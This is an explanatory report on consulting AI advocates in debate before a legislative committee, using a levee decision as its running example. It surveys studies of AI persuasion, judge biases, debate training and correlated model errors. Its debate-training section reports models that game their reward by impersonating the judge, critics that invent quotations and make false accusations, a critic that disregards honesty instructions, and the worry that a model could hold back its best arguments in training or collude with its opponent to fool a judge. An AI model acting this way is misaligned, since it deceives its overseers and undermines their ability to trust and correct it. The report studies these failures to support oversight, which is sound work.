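The other advocate also could not respond to the technique, because its speeches stayed as they were in the original debate. It never pointed out a false choice or asked what a piece of jargon meant, and debate is supposed to protect the judge through such replies. The experiment is good evidence that people often miss these tricks by themselves, but weaker evidence that they would miss them after an opponent had explained them.

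Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side the researchers had manipulated. The judges who identified it had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them from it, but because the question came after the verdict, judges who had just rejected an advocate may also have been quicker to call it biased.

Speaking order may have mattered more than any of the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each suspect's accuser spoke in the same position in every version of a story. The two figures therefore come from different stories, and the first speakers may have had the stronger cases.

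*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that people without expertise can judge how trustworthy a human expert is partly from tone and confidence. It also raises the question of whether AI models give similar signals. If they don't, cues that serve a legislator fairly well with human witnesses could mislead her about AI advocates, which can sound equally confident on either side.

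### The number of claims

AI systems are also unusually persuasive in ordinary conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the policy topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours, but the AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. These were typed conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

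The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come mainly from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

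Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong (correlation of 0.05).

A committee should therefore rely on the opposing advocate rather than its members' instincts to catch false claims. But the opponent may not have room to answer all of them. An advocate can assert in one sentence that a quarry has reopened, while its opponent may need a paragraph to show that it hasn't. If each has 300 words, the side that makes more claims can leave its opponent without room to answer several of them.

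Truth may have little advantage when there is no opponent. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. The systems were free to lie, and they could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the false persuasion, which is encouraging for debate because an opponent can supply the correction. Telling the system to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting the theories. A committee could easily give both advocates that instruction, though it can't be sure they will follow it.

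In daily life, AI persuasion may be less powerful than such experiments suggest. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. A debate before a committee is different because the members agree to listen to open persuasion.

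Much of AI's effect on people's opinions fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That does little to protect a committee that votes on the afternoon of the hearing. Waiting a few weeks might weaken the influence of a slick presentation, but members may forget the good arguments just as quickly.

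These experiments show how far AI systems can change people's opinions about policy. Someone who changes her mind about housing or taxes hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so only experiments on questions with known answers can show whether AI systems bring people closer to the truth.

### What the judge already believes

Legislators often come to a debate with a position, and an advocate may win just by telling them they are right. Psychologists call the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs *confirmation bias*.

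*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether serving politicians' prior attitudes affect how they read evidence. In survey experiments, 954 Danish politicians interpreted simple evidence about public services, such as figures comparing a public provider with a private one. They were more likely to misread evidence that contradicted their views. Politicians who received more evidence relied more on their prior attitudes, contrary to the study's hypothesis that more evidence would reduce this effect.

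The same could happen in any hearing that mainly produces more evidence. If a member already wants the levee, ten more findings may give her more to interpret in its favour. But the politicians had no opponent to point out that they had misread a figure, so a debate might do better. Staff could also show members the costs and benefits of "project A" and "project B" before revealing which is the levee and which is the buyout of at-risk houses.

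Checking an adviser's answer doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions about law, surgery and an invented language. For each, they saw an AI system's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the subject online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same system. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer without checking.

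Aides who check a disputed fact should therefore not know which answer helps which side, if staff can arrange this. An aide can phone the quarry to ask whether it is open and how much clay it can supply without knowing that a yes would help the levee's advocate.

*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, an article from Stanford's business school, describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing position when they thought the message came from AI rather than a person. A member might therefore listen more willingly to an AI advocate's case against her levee than to the same case from a political rival. But being open to a message doesn't mean judging it well, and this openness could also help a misleading advocate.

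### When one advocate is more skilled

Two companies' systems are unlikely to be equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. If a committee assigned Claude to argue for a levee and Grok to argue against it, the levee's side might win because Claude is more persuasive, whatever the levee's merits.

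Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much an advocate's skill affects the verdict when both sides argue. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, then decided between randomly chosen pairs of arguments by different advocates. Each advocate was equally likely to argue for either party, so each would win about half the time if only the merits mattered.

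The measure is how far the stronger advocate's win rate is above one half. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and its rival wins 25, dividing the difference of 50 by twice the number of trials gives a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the two won equally often, and a score of 0.5 means the same advocate always won.

Every AI judge favoured some advocates over others. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and 63% to over 90% of the time in the most uneven pairings.

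These figures are weak evidence of how often an official would reach the wrong answer, because all the judges were AI models and the cases had no agreed right answer. A stronger advocate may also deserve to win because it has found a better legal point. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat a copy of itself without the summary in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. The substance of the arguments therefore mattered at least a little.

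People may also disagree with AI judges about which advocate is stronger. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the same argument in only 100 of them. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. A committee that used an AI judge to check whether its advocates were evenly matched could therefore misjudge how persuasive its own members would find them.

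A low score for being swayed by skilled advocates doesn't prove that a judge is good, since a judge who tossed a coin would also score close to 0. Suttle and Lillis repeated some trials with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The verdict changed in 11% of trials for the steadiest models and in 58% for GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. That model had one of the lowest scores, apparently because it could barely tell strong arguments from weak ones.

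Hearing two sides does have one clear benefit for AI judges: it largely removes sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user, because a debate has no single user's position to agree with. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw its own earlier decision followed by a user's argument against it, it changed its mind in more than half of the trials. When it saw the same kind of argument without its earlier decision, it did so in fewer than a fifth. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy.

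### Swapping the advocates' sides

The most direct way to correct for unequal advocates is to hold the debate twice, with each system arguing once for the levee and once against it. A different group of aides should judge each debate, because hearing the first could affect how they judge the second.

Suppose that the right answer would win 60% of the time with evenly matched advocates, and that the stronger advocate adds 25 percentage points to whichever side it argues. The right answer then wins 85% of the time when the stronger advocate defends it and 35% when the weaker one does. If two groups of judges each hear one of these versions and decide independently, both choose the right answer about 30% of the time and both choose the wrong one about 10% of the time. When the groups agree, they are therefore right about 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a single debate with randomly assigned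 sides.

The drawback is that the groups disagree in the remaining 60% of cases. In most of those cases, the same AI system has won while arguing each side, so the committee should suspect that skill decided the result. It should then look for more evidence instead of treating either debate as decisive.

Swapping sides can't remove an advantage that belongs to the position itself. If the case for the levee is simple and the case against it requires explaining soil mechanics, the levee may win both times even if it is a bad idea. Swapping also fails if a system refuses to argue one side. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Such refusals are generally a good safeguard, but a committee should find out beforehand whether an advocate will argue both sides of its question with equal effort.

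### Word limits and warnings

Fairly good evidence supports equal word limits, since AI's advantage over human experts vanished when it had to write at human length and speed. A limit would matter most if a company's human lobbyist faced an AI system. Between two AI advocates, it mainly prevents one from overwhelming the other with claims, and it leaves less room for hidden flaws. But a limit makes both true and false arguments less persuasive, and it may hurt the side with more to explain.

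Plain-language rules are more speculative because the effect of jargon is so uncertain. A ban on technical terms could also make the advice worse, because "seepage" and "overtopping" are different ways for a levee to fail. A better rule would require a definition at first use and let the opponent challenge any term that adds nothing.

Warning people that AI systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively can make those systems less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which warnings cut the change in people's views by about half. Telling people which way the system would argue made no clear difference beyond the general warning. Hedrih (2026), however, in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an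 experiment in which labeling messages as AI-generated had no effect on their persuasiveness, even though most participants believed the labels.

It is less clear that a warning would help the judge of a debate. She already knows that both advocates have instructions to persuade her. If a warning makes her discount both of them equally, she will stay closer to her initial view, which is harmful if that view is wrong. Orchinik and Rand tested conversations with one persuader on contested political topics, so they could not measure whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad.

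Telling judges what to look for may be more useful than telling them to be suspicious. In the detective experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited things like motive or opportunity. The first group may just have been more careful readers. Still, Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide, and a committee could easily try this.

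### Juries with different weaknesses

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest advocates win. They argued on theoretical grounds that juries whose members have different weaknesses could reduce this risk. Their experiments only partly support this idea, since voting helped human judges but not AI ones.

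Suppose each of 21 judges is right 60% of the time, but a trick cuts this to 40% for any judge who falls for it. The majority is right 83% of the time if no judge falls for it, about 62% if seven do, and only 17% if all of them do.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, shows how little a panel gains when its members tend to make the same errors. The best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. By the study's formula for voting, if the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, the average judgment of 21 judges is only about as reliable as that of two independent ones.

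Differences in party, profession and district can help protect a committee against a trick that works mainly on one group, such as farmers or lawyers. But the persuasion experiments suggest that a long list of claims impresses nearly everyone. If so, diversity offers little protection, and the committee would do better to limit the number of claims.

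## Debate as a way to train AI and as a way to consult it

Most research on debate aims to improve an AI system during training. The developer holds many thousands of debates and uses each verdict to adjust the model slightly. A committee that consults two finished systems about a levee holds one debate and then votes, so a method that works well for the developer may work badly for the committee.

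### What the developer keeps and what the committee hears

In debate training, one copy of a model, the solver, proposes an answer. Another copy, the critic, argues that the answer is wrong, and a judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the developer keeps only the solver's first answer after training, so users never see the critic. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth, and they accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver learns to give correct answers that withstand attack. A committee that consults a debate, however, hears the whole exchange, so a critic's lie may decide its vote.

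Training also rewards both sides for arguing well, whereas a finished system has only its instructions and earlier habits to make it do so. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that, even in theory, verdicts are accurate only if both sides try their hardest to win, and that finished systems with bad aims could collude to fool the judge. They think the most effective way to hold debates with such systems would be to train them for debate first.

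In this kind of training, the solver chooses its own answer, so rewards can train it to choose true ones. A committee that assigns sides may force a system to defend an answer it would have rejected, and the system's position then gives the members no information. They can recover some by asking each system for its own recommendation before assigning sides.

The committee does have one clear advantage, which is time to check claims. In training, the judge is usually another AI model, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words or symbols, more than a person could keep up with. A committee often has weeks before a vote, and its aides can phone people to verify what the advisers say, which the AI judge cannot do.

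### Errors over many debates and over one

Suppose a judge sides with the truth 60% of the time and her mistakes are random. Over 10,000 debates, a model that always gives right answers wins about 6,000 and one that always gives wrong answers wins about 4,000, so training favours right answers. A committee that relies on the same judge for a single debate has a 40% chance of backing the wrong side.

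A judge's consistent weakness may never come up in a single debate, but a model that practises before her thousands of times will probably discover and exploit it. So although training can tolerate a careless judge better than a committee can, it is more vulnerable to a judge who makes predictable mistakes.

A wrong verdict also affects different people in the two uses. In training, one bad verdict changes the model very little, later verdicts can reverse the change, and the developer can discard the model. If a committee rejects a levee that the town needed, the residents suffer the consequences and may not get another chance.

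The safety case sketch that UK AISI published in 2025 depends on this difference. It covers an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it, and it rests on four claims. The first is that training has reached a point where neither side of the debate could do much better by arguing differently. The second is that a system trained to that point is wrong in only a small share of cases. The third is that this share stays small in use because the developer keeps holding debates and retraining the model. The fourth is that so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

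A committee using commercial chatbots cannot assume any of these. The chatbots may never have been trained for debate, nobody retrains them between hearings, and one error about a levee can do great harm. UK AISI acknowledges that the last two claims fail when a few mistakes can do that much harm. It also says that the whole argument is not yet strong, partly because a model might withhold its best arguments in training so that the developer never reinforces them.

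For important research papers, the sketch adds a check that officials could copy. The developer holds several debates about whether a paper contains untrue claims, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If errors are independent across debates, a false paper with a 20% chance of passing each debate has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing five. A sound paper with a 90% chance of passing each debate has a 59% chance of passing all five. But if the judge always overlooks a particular kind of flaw, repeating the debate with the same judge adds no protection against it.

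### An experiment with debate training

Developers often train an AI model by *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), in which another model grades its answers and the grades serve as rewards. The model being trained may then learn *reward hacking*, which means getting high grades without doing the task well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, tests whether a critic reduces reward hacking.

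The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the test problems, and the model it was grading soon did better. After reading a solution and a critique limited to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run, the judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

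| How the model trained | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge grades the solver alone | 72.6% |
| Judge hears the solver and a critic | 74.7% |
| Program grades against the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. That gain is only two percentage points, and the researchers consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Without a critic, the solver's grades kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

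Giving the judge something easier to assess did not have the same effect. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered the solver's peak accuracy and later made the decline worse.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won nearly every debate and made the solver's accuracy collapse. With a limit, it still used bold type and capital letters and quibbled about the wording of problems. In a separate test, when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although the solver also resorted to capitals and accusations.

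In one version, the critic had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. By late training it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic with instructions to attack, because the reward had overridden the instructions. An official can't assume that asking a finished system for honesty will undo habits that training rewarded, though the system might comply, since nobody would be rewarding it for doing otherwise.

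Kenton and colleagues also tried to train the critic to help the judge. They kept the solver fixed and used the correct answers to reward the critic. The critic learned fairly well when rewarded for correctly deciding whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. A critic that can recognise an error may therefore still be unable to convince the judge of it. They suggest that the slow improvement may have occurred because the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or because the judge tended to stick with its initial judgment.

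Other training rules may have their own problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models in prover-estimator debate, in which one side gives probabilities, and studied how its incentives went wrong even after careful efforts to match the rewards to the theory.

### What finished models had shown by 2024

Before this experiment, researchers mostly held debates between finished models and used the results as a guide to what training might do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this on the largest scale, with nine sets of questions and about five million calls to AI models that are now long out of date. They pointed out that, in theory, supervision is sure to be accurate only after debate training is complete, which none of their debates could test.

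AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. When the judges could not see a text that the advocates had read, most of them also did better with debate than unaided. In mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the advocates, debate helped little or not at all. Judges who could read the text did better than those who heard a debate about it. Committee aides who have time to read the key pages of a report should probably do so before listening to anyone argue about them.

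The 2024 study also compared advocates that were assigned a side with advocates that chose their own. Those that chose picked the right answer 84% of the time on text questions that needed no source document. When an advocate chose a wrong answer, judges noticed much more often if it faced an opponent than if it advised alone, but when it chose the right answer, an opponent made judges slightly less accurate. An opponent is therefore most useful where a system's own answers are often wrong or where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

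### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains some of these mixed results. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in grids. A strong model proposed a solution to each and argued for it. A second copy of that model could agree or disagree, so neither copy had to defend an answer it considered wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

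The researchers' scoring of judges gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is correct 60% of the time but scores only 37.5 out of 100. The table compares debate with a single adviser arguing for its own solution. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

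| Advisers and judge | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, single adviser | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

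In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, where the changes could be due to chance, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less after receiving the critic's input, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Since both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, the study cannot show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

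The benefit came mostly from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved. The critic's first statement accounted for almost all of it. Without the later speeches, judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

That seems to conflict with the training experiment, where a reply helped the weakened judge. The difference may be due to how the critics behaved. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree, and when they were wrong, they had usually missed an error rather than invented one. The critic in the training experiment gained only when the solver lost, and it learned to bluff. A right of reply is probably worth keeping whenever an advocate has a side to defend, even if it often changes nothing.

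Judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of the critic, so they would have lost little by accepting its opinion, at least on problems like these. A committee has less reason to accept the critic's opinion, because it doesn't know in advance that the critic is better than the committee's own aides.

### A test for an official's staff

Elasky and colleagues propose testing this before relying on debate. The test measures whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge will check what the critic says.

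For the levee committee, staff could collect old cost studies for finished projects, about half of which turned out to be badly wrong. Aides would first say which studies they trust, and the AI critic would separately do the same. If the critic did no better than the aides, its objections would probably add little. If it did better, the aides would read its objections to a fresh set of studies and again say which they trust. Staff would record whether the aides checked each objection against the study or just repeated it.

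Staff could make the second part stricter by mixing in a few false objections, such as a claim that an open quarry had closed. An aide who agrees with that claim has not made the phone call to check it. The committee needs people who will reject false objections, because a critic that argues to win may invent flaws.

The number of studies also matters. If the aides are right about 24 of 40 projects and the critic about 30, the difference could easily be due to chance. The same success rates across 200 projects, with 120 and 150 right, would be much more convincing. Few legislatures have records of 200 levees, but they could include roads, bridges and other public works, though the results would then be less informative about levees in particular.

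The people who will make the decision should take the test. If aides check every objection but the members vote after hearing a two-minute summary, the aides' good results are little evidence that the members will vote well. The results also apply only to the kind of question tested. A critic that is good at finding errors in construction budgets may be poor at finding them in population growth forecasts.

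### Advisers who try to agree

If judges struggle to choose between two arguments, the advisers could try to settle the question themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two AI models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this up to five times, and a weaker model makes the final choice.

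The researchers tested it on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two advisers had first answered correctly. In the debates, each adviser had to keep defending its first answer.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two independent opinions | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
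| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| An attempt to agree | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

A coin toss between the two advisers would have been right half the time, so the debates did not help these judges choose between them. Cooperation did better on average, but the large gain came from one pair of advisers. With the other pair, judges did best with two independent opinions. The stronger adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average before any discussion, so an official who knew which one to trust could have used its initial answers and skipped the discussion.

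The judge also rarely had a disagreement to settle, because the advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. In about a third of the cases, the advisers had agreed on a wrong answer, which gave the judge no reason to object. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap".

With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about three points for stronger ones. The researchers think stronger judges can learn from the conflict itself. They also assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly. An official cannot verify that assumption, and debate is meant, at least in principle, to work without it.

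A committee could use part of the procedure without giving up debate. Before the hearing, the two systems would list what they agree on and identify the question on which their remaining disagreement depends, such as the price of clay. The advocates would then argue only about that question. Staff should keep each system's original answer, because a system that changed its answer may have been right the first time. They should also check a few of the points of agreement, since no one will challenge those at the hearing.

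### Which training results carry over to a hearing

The most useful training result for officials is that models rewarded for winning over a weaker judge learned tricks that had nothing to do with mathematics, both as solver and as critic. Commercial developers also reward models for impressing human or AI graders, so a committee should expect some of these habits from its AI advocates. Staff can guard against the cruder tricks by removing bold type and capitals and deleting remarks about who is winning. The collapse without word limits is another reason to impose them, though the limit that worked for one AI judge may not suit a committee.

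The improvement in accuracy does not carry over in the same way. It shows that a developer can use debate to train a somewhat better mathematics model. If vendors did the same for policy analysis, an official would benefit just by asking one of their systems a question, without holding a hearing. She would still need evidence that the system was reliable on questions like hers, which debate training alone would not provide.

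The studies of finished models are more relevant to the hearing, but their judges were also AI models, and their questions had answers that researchers could look up or compute. These studies give a committee good reason to test its critic and its aides. They do not show how accurate the committee's own verdicts would be, and experiments with human judges are better evidence for that.

Training research offers even less on questions of value. UK AISI's sketch excludes them, even though it covers only a company's internal research, where UK AISI expects people to be less systematically biased. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no objective answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a plausible story. A model trained to debate before such a judge could learn which appeals to fairness win, whether or not they are good reasons for making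 riverside homeowners pay for the levee.

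## Whether AI systems from different vendors are real rivals

An opposing advocate can expose only the mistakes it notices. Suppose two AI systems each miss a given flaw in a levee study 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If the second system misses the flaw in half the cases where the first does, both miss it 5% of the time.

The committee needs the opponent most for catching flaws that the first system missed. An opponent that misses 10% of flaws overall would catch 90% of these if its misses were independent of the first system's, but only 50% if it shared half of the first system's misses. Testing each system alone would not reveal the difference, because the opponent's overall miss rate is the same in both cases.

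Researchers often measure shared errors by their correlation, which is 0 if two systems' errors are independent and 1 if the systems always err together. Two systems that each miss 10% of flaws and share half their misses have a correlation of 0.44. Recent measurements of leading AI models are near or above that figure.

### How often different systems make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong answers. People who had never met would also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The more worrying result is that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer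 when both erred, even if they came from different companies. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers and allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A committee that lets an AI model pick the winner therefore can't assume the model is neutral just because a third company built it.

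Those models are now old, but newer ones show no improvement. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At those rates, when one is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. Across all the leading models tested, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google.

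Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, three perfect systems will all be marked wrong on the same 3%. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key made little difference for five weaker models, each prompted in two ways. But those models make many more errors of their own.

Adding models from more vendors does not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth by dividing the number of models by 1 + (number of models − 1) × correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, nine models are worth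 about 2.2 votes. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time. *SLMJury* also reports a tiny gain from its best panel and attributes this to its top judges sharing most of their mistakes, though all of its judges were small models.

These results are about voting, but in a debate, a model that would be outvoted can show a judge the statute that supports its answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, less than the best model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Some of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but a debate could help a committee identify the others, provided it has chosen a system that can give them.

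### Where the shared errors come from

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This figure exaggerates how much the models share flaws in judgment, because even good forecasters are surprised by the same events. Two people who each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors, though neither has made a mistake. But all three models also overestimated how often the events would happen, which is a real shared bias.

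Spiro suggests three causes: the models learn from much of the same internet text, their developers adjust them in similar ways using people's ratings, and they have similar internal designs. The study could not separate the effects of these causes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which tested four models on questions about 300 writing systems, gives some support to the first. The models varied in accuracy but tended to err in the same direction on the same features, attributing some to scripts too often and others too rarely.

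Another possible cause is *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs. The new model can inherit the old one's mistakes. Comparing only models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did, reduces this effect but can't rule it out, since a company may train on a rival's outputs.

Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of preference training and found that it slightly lowered the correlation among three small models. They did not identify what causes the much higher correlations among leading models. Until someone does, a committee can't choose a pair of vendors based on how they train their models.

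Systems from different companies may rely on the same information. If every public document lists a quarry as open, both systems will probably treat it as open, even if it has since closed. Giving both advocates recent records from the quarry itself may help more than replacing one with a third company's system.

### Different readings of the same policy

Systems from different vendors pick out different things in the same document. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok score 91 policies on five dimensions, including national security, civil rights and competition, then checked the pattern on 883 more documents. One document was a Biden administration rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. All three chatbots called it a national security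 document when asked simply what it was about. Given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also found its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

Grok typically put more than 70% of its weight on a single dimension. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several goals. Carvão and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether these differences come from training, product design, hidden instructions or ordinary variation between runs, and that an update could change them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), the working paper behind the article, acknowledges that the scoring scheme also contains value choices, so a reading that departs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

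In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) tested whether using different models reduces artificial agreement. Seven AI evaluators read a debate about three policy options and ranked the options, each from an assigned perspective such as safety or simplicity. In some runs one small model played all seven evaluators, and in others a different small model played each one. Sela's measure of agreement reaches 100% when all seven prefer the same option.

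| Policy question | Agreement with one model | Agreement with seven models | Average votes for the most popular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 5.6 of 7, falling to 4.5 |
| Housing costs | 46.0% | 22.9% | 4.5 of 7, falling to 3.4 |

Public housing won 23 of 25 housing debates with one model but only 12 of 35 with seven models, while rent control won 15 of those 35. An official who consulted only the one model might have concluded that people with very different values all favour public housing.

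Part of the effect may come from how Sela chose the models. Sela used a preliminary test to match each model to the perspective it expressed most readily, so the mixed group differed in how well its models suited their roles as well as in who had built them. All the models were much smaller than the ones a legislature would probably use.

Systems that disagree more do not necessarily catch more errors. Three of Sela's evaluators were all assigned to put safety first. One did so consistently, but another often drifted into arguing about efficiency, so they disagreed partly because one did not reliably follow its assignment. Sela also cites earlier work in which mixing models did not reduce agreement on questions with right answers.

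In the levee debate, one system might emphasise the town's safety and the other the burden on taxpayers. The members would learn about a choice that is theirs to make. But both systems could accept the same $3 million estimate for ground works that will cost $203 million.

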